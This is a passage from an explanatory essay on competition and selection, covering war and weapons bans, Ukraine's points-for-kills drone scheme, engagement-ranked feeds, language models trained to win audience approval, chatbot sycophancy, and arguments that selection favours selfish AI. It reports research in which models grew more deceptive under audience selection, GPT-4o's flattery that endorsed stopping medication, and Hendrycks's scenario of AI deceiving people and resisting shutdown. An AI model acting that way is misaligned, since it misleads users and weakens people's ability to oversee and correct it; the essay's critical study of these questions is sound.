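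A society's complexity in one century is a good guide to its complexity in the next, so almost any model of this kind will seem to fit well. The more informative result is that farming and weapons improved the forecast when most other candidates did not. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) found that a state's size and the sophistication of its government did little to predict its military technology. World population, contact between regions, and earlier inventions such as iron-working predicted it much better. This makes it less likely that weapons and complexity are linked because large states invent better weapons.

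The 2022 test has other weaknesses. It measured weapons, but a society can own cavalry without fighting often. Neighbouring societies also borrow from one another, so they are not fully independent cases. Gaps in the records can also mislead. In 2021 Turchin and other Seshat researchers retracted an earlier paper about belief in moralising gods, after critics showed that its conclusion depended on treating a lack of evidence for the belief as evidence that the belief was absent.

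The long-run trend fits a process that favours larger societies but often fails to produce them. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity have been more common than decreases, although many societies shrank or collapsed. *Spread of the cycles* describes a "competitive ratchet" in which productive farming supported armies, which gave farming states an advantage over other groups. Farming and war act together in this account, as they do in the 2022 test.

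### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

War can also select for certain attitudes. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated this in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), using small groups like those of early humans. Each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruists give something up to help their own group. Tolerant people gain from dealing with other groups, while hostile people forgo those gains and make war more likely. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile fight. Groups with more fighters tend to win, and the winners' descendants replace some of the losers.

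Within a group, fighters do worse than their selfish and tolerant neighbours. But suppose two villages have 100 people each, with 60 fighters in the first and 20 in the second. They go to war, and each loses a tenth of its fighters. The first village wins, half of the second village's remaining people die or flee, and the winners' descendants replace everyone lost, bringing the total back to 200.

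| | Fighters before the war | Fighters after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Winners and their descendants | 60% | 57% |
| Remaining losers | 20% | 18% |
| Everyone | 40% | 48% |

Fighters become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population. Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism nor hostility could succeed alone under conditions they thought likely for early humans. A hostile group without altruists has nobody willing to fight its wars, and without war, altruism mostly benefits selfish neighbours. The two traits could spread together, so the same process produced cooperation within groups and harm to outsiders.

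The model's simulated populations tended to end up in one of two conditions. In one, most people were hostile altruists and war was frequent. In the other, most were selfish but tolerant, and groups traded peacefully. So war isn't inevitable in the model, although its peaceful populations are less generous.

Whether war shaped early humans' generosity depends on how often their groups fought. Bowles (2009) estimated from archaeological sites and studies of recent hunter-gatherers that war caused about 14% of deaths. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 mobile hunter-gatherer societies and found that lone individuals committed more than half of them, mostly for personal reasons. If early humans lived like the people in those societies, war may have been too rare to have this effect.

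### Can countries refuse a useful weapon?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe named the general argument military-economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). People can invent many technologies and organise themselves in many ways, but military and economic competition limits which choices can last. A society that rejects a powerful technology will lose ground to societies that use it, and must eventually copy or submit to them. Dafoe expects these limits to show most clearly across large areas and long periods, while a single town, or a country in a quiet decade, has much more freedom to choose.

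If he is right, restraint should last only if rivals are weak, the weapon adds little, or other countries can detect and punish its use. This argument can become circular, because anyone can explain away a lasting ban by saying afterwards that the weapon can't have been very useful. A fair test needs separate evidence of what the weapon could do.

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and armies were soon using thousands of them in its civil wars. After the Tokugawa shoguns united the country, they restricted gun-making, and Japanese weapons fell behind European ones for more than two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the view that this was a deliberate rejection of technology. The historian David Howell has since shown that farmers kept large numbers of guns, mostly to protect crops from animals, so "giving up" is too strong. The shoguns could restrict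 gun-making because they had no serious rival at home and little threat from abroad. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

Chemical weapons are a harder case, because countries have rejected them while facing dangerous enemies. All sides used gas heavily in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use. Italy still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against armies that couldn't retaliate with gas. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because it feared retaliation. Gas was also of limited use against troops with masks. Fear of retaliation and limited usefulness explain much of the restraint, but inspection has since added to it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors had confirmed by 2023 that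 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. However, members can hide weapons, and Fazal considers the response to Syria's sarin attack in 2013 so weak that the taboo on chemical weapons was in doubt.

The treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The ban failed to stop the cheating, but cheating gave the Soviet Union no obvious advantage over the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. American nuclear weapons were still enough to deter an attack.

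The landmine treaty is an example of states abandoning restraint as a threat grows. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had joined the treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 they decided to leave it, citing the danger from Russia. Most members, which do not border Russia, stayed. This is what we would expect if Dafoe's argument is right, and it suggests that a ban is most likely to last when no member depends on the weapon for its survival.

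### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Ukraine has its own units compete for equipment in the war against Russia. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them in an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Brave1's chief executive told The Washington Post (*Ukraine turns war into a video game*, 2026). The programme began as a pilot in August 2024.

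A claim needs at least two videos, usually one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone that films the result. Units upload the videos to DELTA, the military's battlefield software, and specialists check them. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the Defence Ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. A hit means the drone struck its target, which may have survived. The rise could reflect better pilots, more drones, more targets or more complete filming.

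The ministry steers the competition by changing the prices.

| When | Change in points |
|---|---|
| At first | A Russian infantryman earned 3 points |
| By June 2025 | An infantryman earned up to 12 points and a tank 40 |
| By August 2025 | A tank earned 8 points and a drone pilot 25 |
| September 2025 | The ministry doubled the points for striking soldiers |
| March 2026 | New ways of using drones and robots earned a bonus |
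| April 2026 | A drone operator earned twice as much as an infantryman |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone earned air defence units five times as much as a propeller-driven one |

The early values come from *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), and the August values come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes the later changes, though the exact values are now secret.

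Military units respond quickly to changes in the points they earn for kills. *Points For Kills* (Melkozerova, 2025) reports that recorded kills doubled within a month of one increase in the points for killing infantry. Some of the rise in recorded kills may have come from units filming kills they would previously have left unrecorded.

### What spreads, and how fast the enemy copies it

The scheme drives selection in several ways. Units that score well grow, because they can buy more drones. Other units imitate them. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025), a New York Times report, found that some infantry units had created drone teams to earn points. The ministry publishes rankings, and it introduced the bonus for new methods so that it could find good tactics and spread them. Selection also applies to weapons, since soldiers choose among more than 800 products and manufacturers can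 see how theirs perform in combat.

By November 2026, units had received more than 774,000 pieces of equipment through the shop. Averre also describes an archive of about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. Ukraine uses the archive to train AI systems to recognise targets. Britain and Denmark have arranged access to the platform that holds it, so armies that aren't fighting now learn from what Ukraine learns.

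Russia adapts as well. When drones began destroying vehicles near the front, Russian forces pulled their equipment back and sent small groups of infantry forward, and Ukraine then raised the reward for hitting soldiers. Russia pays its own bounties, such as $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank. In 2024 it began to use drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't stop, and Ukraine was producing its own within about a year. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, judged in spring 2026 that the two sides' drones were at "relative parity". By then the zone along the front where drones make movement deadly had widened to 18 to 24 miles. Both sides had become much better at killing each other's soldiers, but neither had gained a lasting lead.

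### What the points leave out

A confirmed hit is a proxy for progress in the war. Soldiers told Shevko about missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines that earned nothing because no second drone could film them. When hits on vehicles earned much more than hits on infantry, some teams chased vehicles while Russian soldiers advanced dangerously close. Other units withheld intelligence from neighbouring units or moved drones away from quiet parts of the front.

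The volunteer leader Vitaliy Deynega, quoted in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, objected that no unit earned points for keeping the Russians from surrounding the city of Pokrovsk. He thought priorities were coming from a table of coefficients when they should come from commanders. Kofman likewise said that killing Russian infantry would not be enough to win the war. The ministry has answered part of this criticism by expanding the list of actions that earn points. Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн* reports that units can now earn them for reconnaissance, delivering supplies and evacuating the wounded.

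A unit can also rank higher because it has more equipment, not more skill. Suppose two units have equally good pilots, and each earns enough points to increase its stock of drones by 20% a month. A unit that starts with 200 drones has about 498 after five months, and one that starts with 100 has about 249. The larger unit ranks higher every month, although both score the same number of points per drone. One pilot compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club without money can't catch up. In mid-2025 many units got only about a fifth of their drones through the scheme, which limited this effect, but the shop has grown a lot since then.

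Late deliveries and payments weaken the link between success and growth. Some units told Shevko in 2025 that they had waited months for drones they had earned. The ministry confirmed in September 2026 that it was paying manufacturers late. It called the delays technical and promised to pay in full. h.ua's *Міноборони підтвердило затримки з оплатами виробникам за програмою «єБали»* (2026) reports that the ministry owed some manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias.

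Points might also encourage unlawful attacks. *Ready Soldier One*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns that a unit chasing points might strike without enough intelligence about the target, or leave questionable footage out of its submissions. But drones are scarce, so a unit that wastes them on doubtful targets will have fewer for targets that count.

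Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands one of the leading drone units, blames selfish commanders for the distortions and says most units cooperate. After his unit and a National Guard brigade destroyed three vehicles together, each commander insisted that the other take credit for one of them. Another commander, quoted in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, said the competition stops as soon as the Russians attack. Unlike rival firms, the units have a reason to cooperate because they all lose if Russia wins.

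## Competition for attention, votes and belief

A false claim can win the approval of shoppers, voters and readers because they rarely ask for as much proof as the Ukrainian specialists who verify drone strikes. Those specialists watch at least two videos before they credit a drone unit with a hit.

This kind of competition selects among messages, the people who write them, and the rules that platforms use to rank them. Competition is harshest among messages. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that about 42 million daily users of Twitter, now called X, write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. A ranking program chooses what each user sees, largely by predicting what they will click, like, share or reply to, which platforms call engagement. Platforms rank by engagement because they sell advertising and earn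 more when people stay longer.

Writers adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing internal Facebook documents, that one Polish political party estimated the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Ranking rules also compete with each other, because platforms test new versions on some users and keep those that hold people's attention or bring them back.

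### When a true claim beats a false one

Suppose two shops sell washing powder to 100 customers, and one falsely claims that its powder removes wine stains. Sixty customers believe the claim and buy there. If more than ten of them had first looked up a test of the powder and gone to the honest shop instead, the dishonest shop would have had fewer than 50 customers and lost to the honest one.

Customers might also discover the lie later. If a fifth of its customers notice the stains each month and switch to the honest shop for good, the lying shop serves 60 customers in the first month, 48 in the second and 38 in the third. By the end of the third month, the honest shop has made more sales in total. But a politician who wins 60% of voters with a false claim has already been elected if they discover the lie after election day.

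Voters also have less reason than shoppers to check the claims made to them. A shopper who looks up a product test keeps the money it saves. A voter who spends an evening checking a candidate's claims gives up the whole evening but shares the benefit of better government with everyone else, and one vote hardly ever decides the result. Checking can therefore be a poor use of each voter's time even if everyone would be better off if all voters did it.

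When checking is rare, false stories can spread faster than true stories. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that false ones were 70% more likely to be shared than true ones. Their main sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, and these may differ from ordinary news.

### Training language models to please an audience

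El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to a language model when an audience selects its messages. This is the experiment on deceptive sales pitches that Language Log quoted. It used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 8 billion parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts), and worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages about the same thing. This is a sales pitch for an electronics product, a campaign statement for a candidate for Congress, or a social media post about a news article. Its instructions tell it to stay faithful to the source.
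2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, choose the message they prefer. Each has a short biography, and one of them is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers train the model on the majority's choice and discard the other message. In the second, text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.
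4. The trained model competes against its untrained version on 1,024 new items for each task. GPT-4o then checks the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour.

The set-up meets Lewontin's three conditions. The messages vary, the audience prefers some of them, and training carries the features of the winners into the next version of the model. These are the shares of messages that the checks flagged:

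| Flagged behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
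| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Most of the rates rose, but the two models moved in opposite directions on disinformation, the measure with the largest change. After training with text feedback, Qwen produced 49 posts with disinformation out of 1,024, up from about 17. Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57, still more than Qwen's, although Llama too became more popular with the audience.

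### How large the bargain is

The paper's abstract pairs each competitive gain with a rise in bad behaviour, but two of the three pairings combine results from different experiments.

| Pairing in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the rise in bad behaviour | Results from the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | A gain of 6.3 with a rise of 5.7%, or 5.9 with 14.0% |
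| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Llama: a gain of 4.9 with rises of 26.2% and 8.5%. Qwen: a gain of 2.4 with rises of 22.3% and 12.5% |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | As stated |

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version repeats these pairings. The mismatch exaggerates the trade-off for sales but changes the overall picture for elections very little.

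The gains are the percentage points by which a trained model's win rate exceeds 50% when it competes with the same model before training. A gain of 6.3 means the simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time. The gains are not increases in sales or turnout. Every shopper had to buy something, so the total number of sales could not change.

Some of the rises in bad behaviour come from only a few messages. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an average of about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 before training and 28, 26 and 26 after. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's checks with human judgements on 20 examples of each behaviour. The two agreed on 18 examples for four of the behaviours and on 16 for unsafe encouragement, so the checks are not accurate enough to confirm a difference of three pitches.

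A few deceptive pitches also can't explain why the trained model won more often. Even if each of those three had turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would account for less than 0.2 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. By the same calculation, Qwen's 32 extra posts with disinformation would account for at most about 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by between 40% and 57%, again from very few cases, but the pitches became hardly any more popular.

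The labels are also imprecise. The disinformation check flagged any message containing a figure that was missing from the source, so it would flag a correct figure that the model added and miss a false claim without numbers. One flagged post had changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

The simulated audience could not punish such errors. The shoppers saw two pitches but not the product description, and could not look anything up. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. The experiment therefore tests a market in which the audience cannot check claims, and in theory truth has no advantage in such a market.

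A second version of the experiment used an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, but the harm was less consistent. Trained models behaved worse than untrained ones in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience, but in only 13 of 20 with the second. Populism and misrepresentation rose on average with both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

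Training made Llama's pitches more appealing to real people as well as to the simulated shoppers. El and Zou showed 38 volunteers pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the volunteers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. They weren't asked to judge whether the pitches were accurate.

El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but every trained model had learned from messages that the audience preferred. Training a model on almost any set of sales pitches might change how it writes, whoever picked them. Comparing the trained models with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much the audience's choices contributed.

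### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports a much larger experiment on how AI systems change people's minds. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

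One method for making models more persuasive resembles selection by an audience. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

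| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling Llama to make things up | No clear effect | −2.5 points |

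The last row suggests that falsehood was not what persuaded people, even though persuasion and accuracy moved in opposite directions in the first and third rows. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. Each additional claim went with a shift of about 0.3 points, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones gave no extra advantage. When a model produced many claims quickly, a larger share of them was wrong. For GPT-4o's March version, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% otherwise.

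Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced a shift of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. That combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average was under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

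This result is less gloomy than if people had preferred lies, because a persuader who could find accurate claims as fast as a rival invents false ones should do just as well. But accurate claims take more work to find, and the persuader has no reason to do that work if the listener can't check 22 claims in nine minutes, the average length of a conversation.

About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. To change people's minds this way, a campaign would first have to get their attention.

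### What engagement ranking promotes

Hostility is one way to win attention. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about their political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing better than emotional language did. But a post can attract readers because they deliberately follow angry accounts, so researchers have to separate the effect of a platform's ranking from users' own choices before they can blame the ranking.

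In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking program would have shown the user, and the other was the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order.

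The tweets the program chose were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological set. The largest difference was in anger, at 0.47 standard deviations. Users said the program's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the program's choices overall, but were less likely to want to see its political tweets than the chronological set's. Engagement was therefore a poor measure of what people said they wanted, mainly for political tweets.

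Asking people what they want removes only some of the hostility. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by how much each user had said they wanted to see them. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because they dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

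X's ranking algorithm may help explain the gap between what people value and what they see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American X users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while posts that the ranking promoted tended to go slightly against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

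Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a platform counted every reply 27 times and every other reaction once, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total score. An angry reply would then bring the user more posts that anger them. The explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it by changing the weight of replies, and the study recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people.

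### Whether gentler feeds lose

If hostile posts keep people on a platform, a platform that shows fewer such posts may lose users to its rivals. Researchers can estimate that loss without a platform's permission, with a browser extension that rearranges a person's feed.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X for a week before the 2024 US election. The extension moved posts expressing hostility to opponents or to democratic norms down some users' feeds and up others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about two and a half degrees colder.

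The extension had no statistically significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. But nearly all the differences pointed towards less engagement with the gentler feed, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025, according to Northeastern University. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with gentler feeds did spend less time on X and gave fewer likes.

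*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months, five new rankings promoted content such as reasonable arguments, reliable news, or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees.

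| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

A company that cared only about time spent on its platform would have adopted the new rankings on X and rejected them on Facebook and Reddit. All three differences are less than half a minute, so competition may leave platforms some room to choose. But users reported slightly worse experiences, and the rankings did not improve their well-being or their knowledge of the news.

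Both experiments probably miss the largest effect of a ranking rule, which is on what writers choose to post. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives a political party no reason to change its posts. If a whole platform stopped rewarding attacks, parties like the one in Poland could gain by writing fewer of them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to produce a larger fall in hostility. Earlier experiments that switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds also left writers' incentives unchanged, and found no effect on hostility between parties.

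### Flattery as a winning strategy

Chatbots compete for the approval of individual users. Developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers. This can favour sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because users usually rate an answer before they find out whether the advice was good.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users so heavily. People had posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

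OpenAI's own tests did not stop the release. Users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable trial results. Public ridicule later led the company to withdraw the version. That may have happened only because the flattery was so crude, since people are less likely to complain about praise they believe.

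In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

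Those preferences would help a sycophantic model to spread, whether developers trained models on user ratings or customers chose the product they liked best. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they actually abandoned a franker chatbot. Part of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology and neither chooses nor rates the chatbot.

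### What makes falsehood and flattery costly

A falsehood can damage its source's reputation long after it has succeeded. In experiments, Sacha Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Hugo Mercier found that one false story among true ones reduced trust in a news source more than one true story among false ones increased it. This loss of trust discourages falsehoods only if the source needs to keep its name. Someone with an anonymous account can start again under a new name, and a chatbot can write the text for thousands of such accounts.

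Fact-checkers check claims so that other people don't have to. Before the 2012 US elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly selected state legislators, warning them that a bad fact-check could damage their reputations. Legislators who got the letters were less likely to receive a negative rating or have their accuracy questioned in public. Either outcome was rare in both groups, so the estimate is based on a small number of cases.

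Checking candidates' claims does not discourage false ones if nobody acts on the results. In experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues showed people corrections of false claims by Donald Trump. Even his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs, but they did not think less of him. If voters respond this way, a candidate loses no support among them when a false claim is exposed.

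Users can also punish a platform by leaving, and companies track this. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking posts partly by users' survey answers can make people more likely to stay. A company that judges its ranking by whether users return next year has a reason to avoid posts that users click on but later regret.

Quitting a social media platform is hard when everyone else stays on it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students would have to be paid $59 on average to give up TikTok for a month while other students kept using it. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. Like the farmers on the lake, many students were using something they wished nobody used, and no student could gain by stopping alone.

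Companies that supply AI models can refuse to train them for some contests. When El and Zou tried to repeat their election experiment with GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's training service rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the jobs for sales and social media. A campaign could get around the refusal by using Qwen or Llama, which anyone can download and train.

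## Competition among AI systems and their developers

Users reward flattery, so it spreads among chatbots. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, expects competition to favour more dangerous traits, such as deceiving people and resisting shutdown. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary. Companies and armies adapt them to different jobs and set them different limits. One company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught.
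2. New systems resemble old ones. Developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate whatever worked.
3. Some systems spread more than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.
4. Competition pushes people to hand over control. A firm whose AI has needed no correction for a year stops checking its work, and firms that keep checking fall behind.
5. Selfish systems spread furthest, even if some developers build altruistic ones.
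6. AI generations can be very short, so all this could happen quickly.

Lewontin's conditions for selection are variation, resemblance across generations and unequal success, and AI systems plainly meet them. The dispute is about whether people will give up control and whether selfish systems will do best.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could read. Today's leading systems learn from data, and their developers can't fully explain how the systems work. Developers evidently accepted this loss of transparency because learned systems perform better, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

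Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems mainly because they have more options. A system willing to break the law when it can get away with it can do everything a law-abiding system can, and sometimes something more profitable. He also argues that the usual routes to cooperation will fail between people and far more capable machines. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer. Kin selection would favour AI systems that help other AI systems, and a group made up entirely of AI systems would do better than one with slower human members.

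He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an AI system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that replaces workers is selfish by this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand. Selfishness in this sense will almost certainly spread, because people pay for software that saves labour. But this doesn't show that systems that fight to stay switched on will also spread, and the catastrophic version of the argument depends on such systems.

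### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks's conclusion was far too strong for a purely verbal argument. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he noted that biology and economics are full of formal models and asked why Hendrycks had not built one. He wanted such a model to reflect that, at least at first, people will copy and recommend the systems that please them, and that few employers look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to reflect that people can tie an AI system's rewards to its results, as they do with employees, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

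The replicator equation gives a very simple model of this competition. Suppose an honest AI sales agent earns its owner $100 a day. A ruthless one earns $120 but does an average of $40 of damage a day by selling people things they don't need. If the owner has to pay for all the damage, the ruthless agent earns its owner a net $80 a day. Even if it starts with half the market, its share falls below 10% after ten rounds. If other people bear three-quarters of the damage, the ruthless agent earns its owner a net $110 a day. Even if it starts with 1% of the market, it holds more than half after 49 rounds.

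Cowen is right that people select the agents. In both versions, owners choose the one that suits them best. The outcome depends on who bears the damage, as it did with smog checks and hospitals.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich further develop the idea that people do the selecting. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and that it has produced many gentle dogs.

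Boudry and Friederich borrow from Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian case, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses the survivors. AI development differs in each respect. Engineers redesign large parts of a system at once, companies borrow from their rivals as well as from their own earlier products, and people decide what to release. Boudry and Friederich consider this human selection the most important difference, because the winning traits are then the ones those people want.

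By one definition, people have domesticated an animal when they control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, while AI systems are so far fully domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army that develops AI to kill people controls its copying, just as breeders of fighting dogs control the dogs' reproduction.

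Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. In an appendix, he argues that competitive pressure leaves people little real choice about which AI systems to select, so nearly all industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection. A breeder who has to win dog fights to stay in business will breed fierce dogs, even if he would rather have gentle ones. Hendrycks adds that people may come to depend on some systems too heavily to withdraw them.

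Boudry and Friederich reply that competitive industries can become safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the legal settlements that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. But airline passengers, like the English hospital patients, suffer from their own bad choices, and everyone hears about a crash. The owner of a ruthless sales agent is more like the driver who wants a smog certificate, because the harm falls on other people. Strict regulators also helped make both industries safer, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate. It has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand it less well than they understand a reactor.

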